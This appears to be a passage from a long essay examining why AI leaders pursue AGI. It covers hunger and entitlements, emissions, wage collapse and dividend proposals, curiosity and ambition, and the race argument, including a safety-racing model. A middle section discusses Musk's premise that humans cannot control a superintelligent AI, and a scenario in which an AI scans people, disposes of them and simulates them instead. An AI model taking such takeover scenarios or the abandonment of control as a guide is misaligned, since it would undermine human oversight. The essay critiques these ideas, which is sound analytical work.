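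A few years either way would hardly matter to somebody escaping poverty. The bigger problem is that no large economy has sustained 20 per cent annual growth for a decade. Growth of 10 per cent has a precedent, but the other 10 points depend on Amodei's expectations of powerful AI.

### Hunger where there is food

The Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s is the best evidence that knowledge can relieve hunger. Plant breeders developed high-yielding wheat and rice, which farmers grew with more fertiliser and irrigation. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Amodei hopes that AI could bring a second Green Revolution through better crops and more efficient supply chains.

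Hunger persists despite an abundant food supply. In *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2025*, the UN's food agencies estimated that 673 million people, or 8.2 per cent of humanity, went hungry in 2024. The share had fallen slightly since 2022, but in Africa it was rising and had passed 20 per cent. Yet the world's food supply provides nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, which is more than most people need. India, the world's largest rice exporter, has about 170 million undernourished people.

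The economist Amartya Sen explained how this can happen in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). People eat what they can grow, buy, earn or claim from the state, and Sen calls the food they can get in these ways their entitlement. People who lose their entitlement can starve even when the markets are full. His main case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which by his estimate killed about three million people. The food supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had raised the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers, and labourers and fishermen died in large numbers.

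Some critics, notably the economist Peter Bowbrick, argue that Bengal's crop statistics were unreliable and that the shortage was worse than Sen believed. Even if they are right about Bengal, Sen has other cases, such as the Bangladesh famine of 1974, when there was more food per head than in the years just before and after.

War is now a leading cause of the most severe hunger. The *Global Report on Food Crises 2025*, produced by the UN and other agencies, counted 295 million people in 53 countries facing acute hunger in 2024. Conflict was the main driver in 20 of those countries, where about 140 million of these people lived. More food or better logistics would help them less than a ceasefire or an army allowing food deliveries through.

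Still, in some places the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, and AI is already useful there. Many Indian farmers depend on the monsoon, and a farmer who sows too early can lose the seed in a dry spell. In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states forecasts of when the rains would arrive, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with NeuralGCM, a Google model that uses both atmospheric physics and machine learning. The rains came early that year and then stalled for about three weeks, a pause the forecasts had predicted.

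In a telephone survey that the ministry ran afterwards in two states, between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. But the farmers were answering the ministry that had sent the forecasts, and the survey had no comparison group. An earlier experiment with an older kind of forecast gives better evidence that farmers act on such information. For *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), Burlig, Jina, Kelley and colleagues gave monsoon forecasts to farmers in villages chosen at random from 250 in the state of Telangana. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops.

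Neither result shows that fewer people went hungry. The forecasts help people who have land, and landless labourers gain only if better harvests bring them more work or cheaper food. But the programme used specialised weather models, not AGI, to reach 38 million farmers at the cost of a text message each.

### Emissions that AI could save

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said at a conference in Washington in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. Whether this is a good bet depends partly on how much AI adds to emissions and how much it could remove.

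The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, estimated both in *Energy and AI* (2025). Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 for all purposes, from email to AI, or around 1.5 per cent of the world's total. The agency projected that this would rise to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today. The table gives its estimates of the carbon dioxide involved.

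| | Million tonnes of CO₂ a year |
|---|---|
| Data centres' electricity, at the time of the estimate | 180 |
| Data centres' electricity in 2035, central projection | 300 |
| Data centres' electricity in 2035, if AI grows much faster | 500 |
| Possible savings in 2035 from wide use of existing AI applications | 1,400 |

On these figures, AI could cut emissions by nearly three times as much as data centres would add, even in the fast-growth case. The savings would come from things AI can already do, such as running factories and buildings more efficiently and finding methane leaks, so they require no breakthrough, let alone AGI. But they are modest, at a little under 4 per cent of the roughly 38 billion tonnes that the world's energy system emitted in 2024.

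The savings are less certain too, because they depend on millions of factory managers, landlords and grid operators adopting the tools, while companies are already building the data centres. The agency found no momentum towards that adoption and warned that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. People may also use more energy if it becomes cheaper.

AGI matters for other emissions savings, those that need new inventions. Amodei names clean energy technology, machines that remove carbon from the air, and laboratory-grown meat that would replace some factory farming. He concedes that a lack of technology isn't the only obstacle, but argues that research could make cutting emissions so much cheaper that many objections would no longer matter. He has a point, because the price of a clean technology affects political will. Solar power fell in price by about 90 per cent in the 2010s,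 and governments that had refused to subsidise it at the old price could buy it at the new one.

But now that solar power is cheap, the next constraint is connecting it to the grid. In 2023 the agency counted at least 1,500 gigawatts of renewable projects at an advanced stage of development that were waiting for a grid connection. New lines often take 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build, compared with 1 to 5 years for solar and wind farms. Better solar panels would not shorten the wait. A machine that is good at planning might shorten it somewhat, though landowners and courts would still need time to make decisions.

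Schmidt's bet has another drawback. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so each year spent waiting for AGI adds warming that a later invention would have to undo. The bet is reasonable for inventions that nobody knows how to make otherwise, but it is a poor reason to delay what existing tools could do now. People can use those tools while they develop AGI.

### Growth without wages

Sen's account of famine also shows what could go wrong with abundance. People without land buy food with their wages, so they depend on how much food a day's wage buys. An AI that does most work as well as people would push down both wages and prices. If food became 90 per cent cheaper and a labourer's wage fell by 95 per cent, the labourer could buy half as much food as before, even though the world was much richer.

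In 2021 Altman acknowledged that power would shift from labour to capital and that, if policy didn't adapt, "most people will end up worse off than they are today". But he thinks people will find new jobs, as they did after the industrial revolution, partly because people care about other people and not much about machines.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei uses farming to explain why he doubts that workers will recover from AI as they did from earlier automation. Early farm machines made each farmer more productive, and wages rose. Even when machines did 90 per cent of the job, people could do ten times as much of the remaining tenth. Eventually machines did nearly everything, and farm workers moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei thinks workers may not be able to move to new jobs this time, because a machine with most human mental abilities would also be good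 at those jobs. He predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, while the economy grows by perhaps 10 to 20 per cent a year.

The standard reply comes from the theory of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, it is still efficient to leave people the work where their disadvantage is smallest, because AI can produce more value elsewhere. Amodei accepts this for the early years, and in 2024 he thought it might hold a little past the arrival of powerful AI. But if AI were thousands of times more productive, he argues, even the small cost of dealing with a person might exceed the value of that person's work. The theory also guarantees only that people will have some work, which could pay very little.

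East Asia grew rich largely by selling goods that low-paid workers made in factories. If robots can make those goods cheaply anywhere, poor countries that haven't yet industrialised lose their main advantage. Amodei mentioned this problem in 2024 but left it to economists and policymakers. It weakens the precedent he cites, since the 10 per cent growth he hopes AI advisers could repeat came from a strategy that AI may have closed off.

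People who lose economic power could lose political power too. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts that AI might create a superabundant world, but he examines an unlikely and much worse outcome, in which AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. Amodei similarly fears that the social contract may fail when the economy no longer needs people, because that need is part of why governments have to listen to them.

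### Who would get the money

The leaders agree that markets alone won't share the gains. Altman suggested in *American Equity* that every adult US citizen should get a yearly share of the country's GDP, and in 2021 he worked out a method. An American Equity Fund would take 2.5 per cent of the value of large companies each year, in shares, and 2.5 per cent of the value of all privately held land, in dollars. All citizens over 18 would receive part of the fund.

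Altman's figure of $13,500 a year per adult is easy to check. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and the land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade and that the tax would then lower their value by 15 per cent, leaving $136 trillion. A yearly tax of 2.5 per cent on that, divided among 250 million adults, comes to about $13,600 each. He assumed that companies would grow no faster than their average over the past century, so most of the dividend doesn't depend on AGI. Congress could have passed a tax like this at any time with enough political will, although Altman may be right that rapid growth would make it easier to accept.

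OpenAI has since made a less specific proposal in a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It calls for a national wealth fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to American citizens (Fortune, 2026). Goldman (2026) reports that critics saw OpenAI's policy ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Later in 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman was discussing a 5 per cent government stake in OpenAI with the Trump administration. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth about $200 per American adult, and its yearly returns would be a small fraction of that.

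*Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* (Stanford, 2026) criticizes all such proposals for leaving the shares with the government and not explaining how citizens would receive any money. This is unfair to Altman's 2021 plan, which specified the accounts, the payments and a ban on borrowing against them. The criticism is fairer to the government stake and to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that every major AI laboratory put half its stock into a public fund.

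Amodei's remedies rely more on ordinary taxes and have grown more concrete. In 2024 he suspected that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, working or not, would be "only a small part of a solution". In his 2026 policy essay he proposed wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay people lose when they have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If the demand for labour fell permanently, he would add long-term income support, such as a basic income paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, or an investment account for every person. He and Anthropic's other founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He describes measures like these as ways to buy time.

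Almost all of this money would stay in the United States. Altman's and OpenAI's funds would both pay American citizens. Amodei writes mainly about American policy. He thinks most of it applies elsewhere, but a country without AI companies has none to tax. Hunger is concentrated in Africa and South Asia, where nobody would be entitled to a payment under these plans. People there could benefit from cheaper goods, if they still had wages, or from philanthropy and foreign aid, which donors can withdraw. Amodei writes that leaving the developing world behind would be "a terrible moral failure" and that AI companies and the governments of rich countries must both help prevent it, but none of the taxes or funds he and Altman propose would do so.

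## Curiosity and the wish to achieve something great

Some people who work on AGI would want it even if it never produced cures or cheap food, because they think a machine with general intelligence is one of the most interesting things anybody could make. Academic projects in particular tend to state such intellectual goals.

Some of these leaders want to understand minds by building one. Their view resembles a sentence the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard when he died in 1988: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Others want the finished machine to help them understand nature, and many want both.

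Building intelligent machines has so far taught their makers less about intelligence than one might expect. Engineers create a modern AI system by writing a learning procedure and running it on enormous amounts of data, rather than by assembling the system piece by piece. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read off what they mean. Elon Musk told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that xAI was trying to develop "debuggers" that could trace a mistake to its origin inside a model, and he praised Anthropic's work on the same problem. Someone who only wanted to understand minds could spend a career studying existing models without building a more powerful one.

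### "Too sweet"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the brain) underlies today's chatbots, spoke frankly about curiosity as a motive in 2015. He was talking at a Royal Society conference in London with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about the dangers of superintelligence. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton said he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought that political systems would use it to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

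Hinton separated his motive from the usual arguments used to justify the work, and he did so without being pressed. People rarely do this so clearly. He had nothing to gain by it, especially in front of Bostrom, so there is little reason to doubt him. But he was speaking for himself, and he was a researcher at Google, not the head of a company.

Hinton left Google in May 2023. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that Hinton regretted his life's work because it can be hard to stop bad actors from misusing AI. TechPowerUp quotes him as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but he no longer thought so.

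Hinton had changed his mind much less about the danger than about when AGI would arrive. In 2015 he already expected governments to abuse AI, and he told a reporter that less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he didn't expect success before 2070, when he would have been over 120. Curiosity seems to have been reason enough for him only while he believed success was far off. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton, also expressed regrets in May 2023. "You could say I feel lost," he said (Pringle, 2023, *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*).

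At the same Royal Society conference, Hassabis called DeepMind an "Apollo Program" and talked about artificial scientists that would help with climate change, disease and poverty. But he said at Stanford that questions ranging from the nature of time to consciousness first drew him to AI, and no patients or customers are waiting for those answers. He wants AGI partly as a tool for finding out what reality is like, much as an astronomer wants a bigger telescope.

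### What Oppenheimer was talking about

Hinton's word "sweet" echoes Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. When people asked Hinton how he could work on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*, published after he left Google, repeats the New York Times' observation that he no longer says this.

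Oppenheimer explained his change of mind about the hydrogen bomb on 13 April 1954, at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints the testimony. In October 1949, weeks after the Americans learned of the first Soviet atomic test, Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised the United States against an all-out effort to build the bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". President Truman went ahead anyway. By 1951 Edward Teller had found an approach that looked as if it would work, and Oppenheimer testified that if the committee had known of it in 1949, he could not well imagine its report having the same tone.

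Hinton's paraphrase leaves out the second half of Oppenheimer's sentence, which says that you argue about what to do with the thing only after your technical success. Oppenheimer added that the moral and political issues were "never again mentioned" in the committee's later advice on the programme.

The comparison holds in that both men had seen the danger clearly and said that an attractive technical problem had outweighed it. But Oppenheimer had another reason. With the later technical knowledge, he said, the committee would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. A design that works for American physicists works for Soviet ones too, so the qualities that made it attractive also suggested that a rival could build it. Hans Bethe, who had worked under Oppenheimer during the war, testified that he began work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 mainly in the hope of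 proving it impossible. Once it looked possible, he felt that the United States should have it first.

Hinton did not mention rivals in 2015, but in 2023 he consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". This is a weak version of the race argument.

A hydrogen bomb can only be used as a weapon, and a committee can ask whether it wants one. AGI also differs from the bomb in that it might cure diseases as well as arm tyrants. A curious researcher can therefore offer far better reasons for building it than Oppenheimer's colleagues had, but this makes it harder for anyone, including the researcher, to tell whether those reasons are what motivates him.

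### Would a curious machine keep people?

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, its website gave the company's goal as "to understand the true nature of the universe" (Dezeen). Musk joked that the mission could also read "What the hell is really going on?" (Fox Business, *Musk tells Twitter users xAI will aim to solve mysteries*). He also said that nothing should count as AGI until it has solved at least one fundamental question, a test unrelated to paid work, according to CMSWire's summary of his remarks. The mission fits a view he has held for years, that the more consciousness there is, "the more we are able to understand the reality that we live in" (Fortune, 2024).

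Curiosity probably isn't why he founded the company, though. In the same launch discussion he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He would not want a pause if he mainly wanted to know the answers. He gave the machine the goal of understanding the universe largely because he thinks that goal would make it safe.

As he set it out at launch and, more fully, in the 2026 interview, the argument has four premises:

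1. People will not be able to control an AI that is vastly more intelligent than they are, so its own goals will decide what happens.
2. xAI can give its AI, Grok, the goal of understanding the universe, and Grok will keep that goal as it grows more intelligent.
3. An AI with that goal would find humanity more interesting than anything it could get by eliminating humanity.
4. An AI that finds humanity interesting would keep it alive and let it prosper.

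Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that if people could keep control of AI, they would do better with one that obeys them. They could order it to be curious, and to stop if it started vivisecting people. Musk's plan to build a curious AI makes sense only for someone who has given up on control, and Musk says he has.

Giving an AI a goal is hard whatever the goal is. Developers reward behaviour that looks right, but many different goals produce the same behaviour. Alexander imagines an AI that earns its rewards by uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune. Its learned goal might be complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to get if the solar system were empty. Musk concedes that he can offer only probabilities. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a post on an online forum, argues that curiosity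 is about as hard to instil as human values, in which case developers might as well try to instil those values instead.

Patel doubted that people are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the available atoms. Musk replied, quite reasonably, that getting rid of humanity would only slightly increase the number of robots, all much alike, and would destroy the information about how humanity might develop. On this view, people survive because they are unusual and keeping them takes few resources. But the AI might be able to get the information another way. Alexander suggests that it would scan everybody, dispose of the originals and run simulations.

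The argument depends mainly on its last premise, that an AI would treat well what it finds interesting. Being curious about something is a reason to keep it available for study, but not a reason to care how it fares. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander writes, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI that found both happy and miserable people instructive might arrange for half of humanity to flourish and use the other half as a control group.

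Musk's example illustrates the problem. When Patel pointed out that humans are curious but have not been expanding the territory of chimpanzees, Musk replied that humans have set up protected zones for them. That is true, but humans have also cleared much of the forest where chimpanzees lived and infected captive ones with hepatitis for medical research, which the US National Institutes of Health supported until 2015. Researchers chose chimpanzees for those experiments because they are so much like people, which is also what makes them interesting.

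Musk puts equal stress on truth-seeking, since an AI with false beliefs can't discover new physics. Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi scientists also sought the truth in physics. Musk answered that a scientist trapped in a system need not believe in it, and cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, whom he said the Nazis had put on death row. The Gestapo arrested von Braun in 1944 but released him after about two weeks, and he went back to work on rockets that concentration camp prisoners were assembling underground. Rocket tests can expose an engineer's mistakes about physics without revealing his indifference to the prisoners.

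Just after the exchange about chimpanzees, Musk said he would tell the AI, "Hey, Grok, that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness." This instruction to favour people doesn't follow from wanting to understand the universe. It is also the kind of moral programming he had hoped to avoid in 2023, because it raises the question of whose morality to use.

### Being the one who did it

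Curiosity and ambition are easy to confuse, because both make people work very hard on AGI for reasons other than money. They come apart when somebody else gets there first. A curious person can read the other team's paper and be satisfied, whereas a person who wants greatness or fame has lost. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists fight so bitterly over priority because recognition is what science pays them in, and it goes to whoever was first. Ambition therefore gives people a reason to hurry that curiosity alone does not, or not to the same degree. (Curious people die too, and someone who has wondered about consciousness since childhood may not be content to leave the answer to the next century.)

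Hassabis has said that AGI always seemed to him the most fascinating and important thing to spend a life on. The remark contains a little of both motives, since "fascinating" expresses curiosity about the problem and "important" at least partly expresses a wish to do something great with his life. His wish that researchers had built AGI slowly in something like CERN counts against fame as his main motive, since hundreds of people share the credit for what CERN does. However, he said this after that path had closed, when saying it required no sacrifice.

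Altman was more direct at a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, where he explained why he had taken no shares in OpenAI. He said he had enough money and wanted more of other things, namely an interesting life, impact, and a place in the conversation. He called these selfish benefits. The last two are close to fame, and both depend on running a company that attracts so much attention.

Leaders seldom say they want to be famous, so their comments about one another are useful. Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay that he is often put off by the way AI company leaders talk about the world after AGI, as if it were their mission to bring it about single-handedly, like prophets. He thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. He was describing competitors, which is a reason for some skepticism, though he also made it a rule to avoid that tone himself.

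### Is curiosity a good enough reason?

Scientists have long defended curiosity on the ground that nobody can tell in advance which knowledge will matter. After the electron was discovered at Cambridge in 1897, physicists there toasted it at their annual dinner, hoping it would never be of use to anybody, but the discovery led to electronics. Neural networks are another example, since researchers struggled for decades to get them to work well, and someone who only wanted money would have given up. Curiosity also encourages honesty in one respect, because a researcher who wants to know the answer has no reason to prefer a flattering one.

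This defence fits studying minds better than building them. The electron existed before physicists looked for it and would have behaved the same way if they hadn't. An AGI would be something new that acts in the world, and a company could sell it within weeks of finishing it.

One criticism of curiosity is that it narrows attention. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that researchers do not start by asking what will become of humanity. They have "little goals", he said, such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or generate convincing videos, while short-term profits drive the owners. Each little goal is harmless and absorbing, and no one has the job of considering their combined effect. Oppenheimer's committee worked in much the same way after 1950, when its question had become how to proceed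 with the bomb.

Experts can also put off the question by believing that success is far off. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper, was irritated by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells this story to AI researchers as a warning, and Hinton's estimate of 2070 now looks like a similar mistake.

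Curiosity doesn't have to make a scientist careless. Szilard was as curious as Rutherford, but he worried about the consequences from early on. He tried to keep his chain reaction patent secret, and in 1939 he urged other physicists to hold back their results. In July 1945 he organised a petition asking Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first publishing the terms of surrender and giving the country a chance to accept them. The petition had no effect, because by then the scientists could no longer withhold the bomb.

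## Getting there first: the argument that AGI is coming anyway

Hinton's normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it, only excuses work that is already finished. It becomes a reason to start if you add that the somebody else would do it worse. This is the race argument, and leaders of AI companies turn to it when people ask why they are building something they themselves call dangerous. In full, it has five premises:

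1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever any one company or country decides.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely shape what it does to the world.
3. Some of the likely builders are more reckless or more malicious than others.
4. We are among the better ones.
5. By joining in, we improve the outcome by more than we speed up the race.

So we should build AGI, and we should try to lead.

Evidence can count for or against the forecasts that somebody will build AGI, that the first builder will shape it, and that a newcomer will do more good than harm. The argument also relies on founders' judgements that their rivals are worse and that they themselves are better. Outsiders learn almost nothing from hearing founders say they are better, because nearly everyone who founds a laboratory believes it. They can't all be right, since the founders of several competing laboratories have believed it at the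 same time.

The argument assumes that a new laboratory won't speed up the race much, but people who make it usually leave this premise out. Such a laboratory hires researchers, draws in investors and frightens its competitors. If that brings AGI much closer, the newcomer could leave the world worse off even if it is as careful as its founders think.

The premise about the first builder depends on how long a lead lasts. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In most industries, a lead of a few months would not let anyone shape the world. With AGI it would matter if something like Good's intelligence explosion happened during those months, but otherwise competitors would soon catch up.

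### Google, OpenAI and China

OpenAI's founders started it partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which their lawsuit later made public, Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. He didn't explain in the email why he objected to Google. Musk had his own reasons, including a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page over whether it would matter if machines replaced people.

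Six years later Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic on a different version of the argument. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he saw the chance of disaster from AI as dependent on how its builders behave, rather than fixed like the odds of a dice roll, so a careful company can lower it for everyone. Other companies can adopt its published safety methods, and they compete with it for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

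The denial is only partly convincing, because Amodei also writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that by being ahead, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as on safety. Since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still push the others to improve, thezvi doesn't think the extra influence on safety justifies speeding up the field.

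Anthropic's other reason for staying near the front is that researchers can't make AI safe without advanced AI to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares working on the safety of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a better argument for giving safety researchers access to powerful models than for having their employer build them. The essay also proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, access similar to employees'. If this works, researchers could do a lot of safety research at other companies' laboratories. They would still have no say in how those companies train their models, which is probably the best remaining argument for owning a laboratory.

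In the version of this argument about China, "we" means the democracies. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This claim is easier to defend than one founder's low opinion of another, because anybody can compare how governments treat their critics. It supports an American lead, but it does not show that any particular American company should exist.

The argument that AGI is coming anyway also doesn't settle how fast to develop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against a view it calls "AGI Racing", which holds that a country should avoid rules that would slow its own developers and should try to slow its competitors.

 

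Amodei wants to hold back foreign competitors, including through tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, but he also wants laws that would slow American companies. He wants to keep the American lead wide and use some of it to work on safety.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how competition could lead teams to neglect safety. Their model has five quantities:

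- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).
- *µ* is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When it is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

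Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*.

Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They choose the same *s*, so each has an even chance of winning. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Its own victory is worth *s* to it and the other team's is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing gains it *se*, and the expected gain from trimming is *εse*/*µ*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/2. The team stops trimming when the gain equals the loss:

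*s* = *µ*/(2*e*)

If *µ* and *e* are both 1, each team settles on *s* = 0.5, and the world has a 50 per cent chance of disaster. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams minded losing half as much, *s* would rise to 1 and the danger would disappear. With *n* teams, the 2 in the formula becomes *n*, so five teams with *µ* and *e* at 1 settle on *s* = 0.2.

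The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* = 1, calculated from the equations that Armstrong and colleagues derived for different states of knowledge.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

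Risk rises with enmity and, in this table, with the number of teams. Surprisingly, it is lowest when the teams know least. Adding teams can also lower the risk. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

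When teams know each other's capabilities, a race is more dangerous if they are closely matched. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and has a safety level of *s*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning would then be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore keep its place with a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows safety of 0.3 and leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster, whereas a lead of 0.8 cuts the chance to 20 per cent.

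This supports Amodei's hope that a wide lead can allow for caution. It also counts against founding a new laboratory to be the careful one, since each new laboratory adds a team and may shrink the leader's margin. No team in the model is better than another. If every founder is convinced that the others would be worse, that conviction counts as enmity in the model and raises the risk whether or not it is true.

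A founder could fairly object that this ignores how some teams care more about safety than others, but in the model, caution makes a team less likely to win. With *µ* = 1, a team that chose complete safety against one rival at 0.5 would win one race in eight. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real laboratories. The teams in the model also have no way to agree to stop, which matters a great deal to whether the race is inevitable.

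### How inevitable is it?

Suppose that AGI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it, and that a team values a rival's safe AGI half as much as its own (an enmity of 0.5). Building it first is then worth 0.7 to the team, and watching a rival build it is worth 0.35. If the risk rises to 90 per cent, the values fall to 0.1 and 0.05, and going first is still better. The danger can't deter a team that expects a rival to go ahead regardless, because the team faces it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model, in which fear of coming second keeps the players racing however large the catastrophe would be.

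Now suppose that a world in which nobody builds AGI is worth 0.8. Every team would prefer that world to winning with a 30 per cent risk, and each builds only because it expects the others to. The belief that the race is inevitable then keeps it going. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. On these numbers it would, if each could trust the others to keep to it.

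The belief that someone else will get there first can also simply be mistaken. The scientists of the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build the atomic bomb first, but the German army had given up on the effort in 1942, so the Americans had no rival for much of the war. Their success then helped start a real race, since Stalin sped up the Soviet project after Hiroshima. OpenAI's history is similar in one respect. Its founders set out to keep Google from winning alone, but former employees later started Anthropic and a co-founder started xAI, creating two more competitors.

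Governments and scientists have also restrained technologies that once looked unstoppable. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and as far as anyone knows nobody has cloned a person. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and most of the world has since joined a treaty against them. But the treaty had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union was able to sign it and still run a huge secret weapons programme for years.

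*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that few companies stood to make money from cloned people or anthrax, whereas Anthropic told investors of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf still thinks that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for AI than cloning or anthrax, because governments wanted them badly. Their spread slowed partly because they need rare materials that inspectors can look for. The most advanced AI needs specialised chips and enormous data centres, which are also hard to hide.

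Better training methods are much easier to hide, and a laboratory can test ideas on a small scale. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei has proposed a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors, which he compares to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thinks is barely possible. The United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, but satellites can't show what an AI system is working on. Inspectors inside the laboratories might be able to find out, but companies have secrets to protect, and thezvi writes that they have not given evaluators the full access they promised. The evaluators would also have to work in China, where Amodei's commitment has no force.

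### What the companies did in 2026

Until February, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous models, committed it to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. This applied even if competitors continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in the race model behaves similarly, taking only as much care over safety as its lead allows.

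In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It explains that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the work. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that no actor was willing to stop alone.

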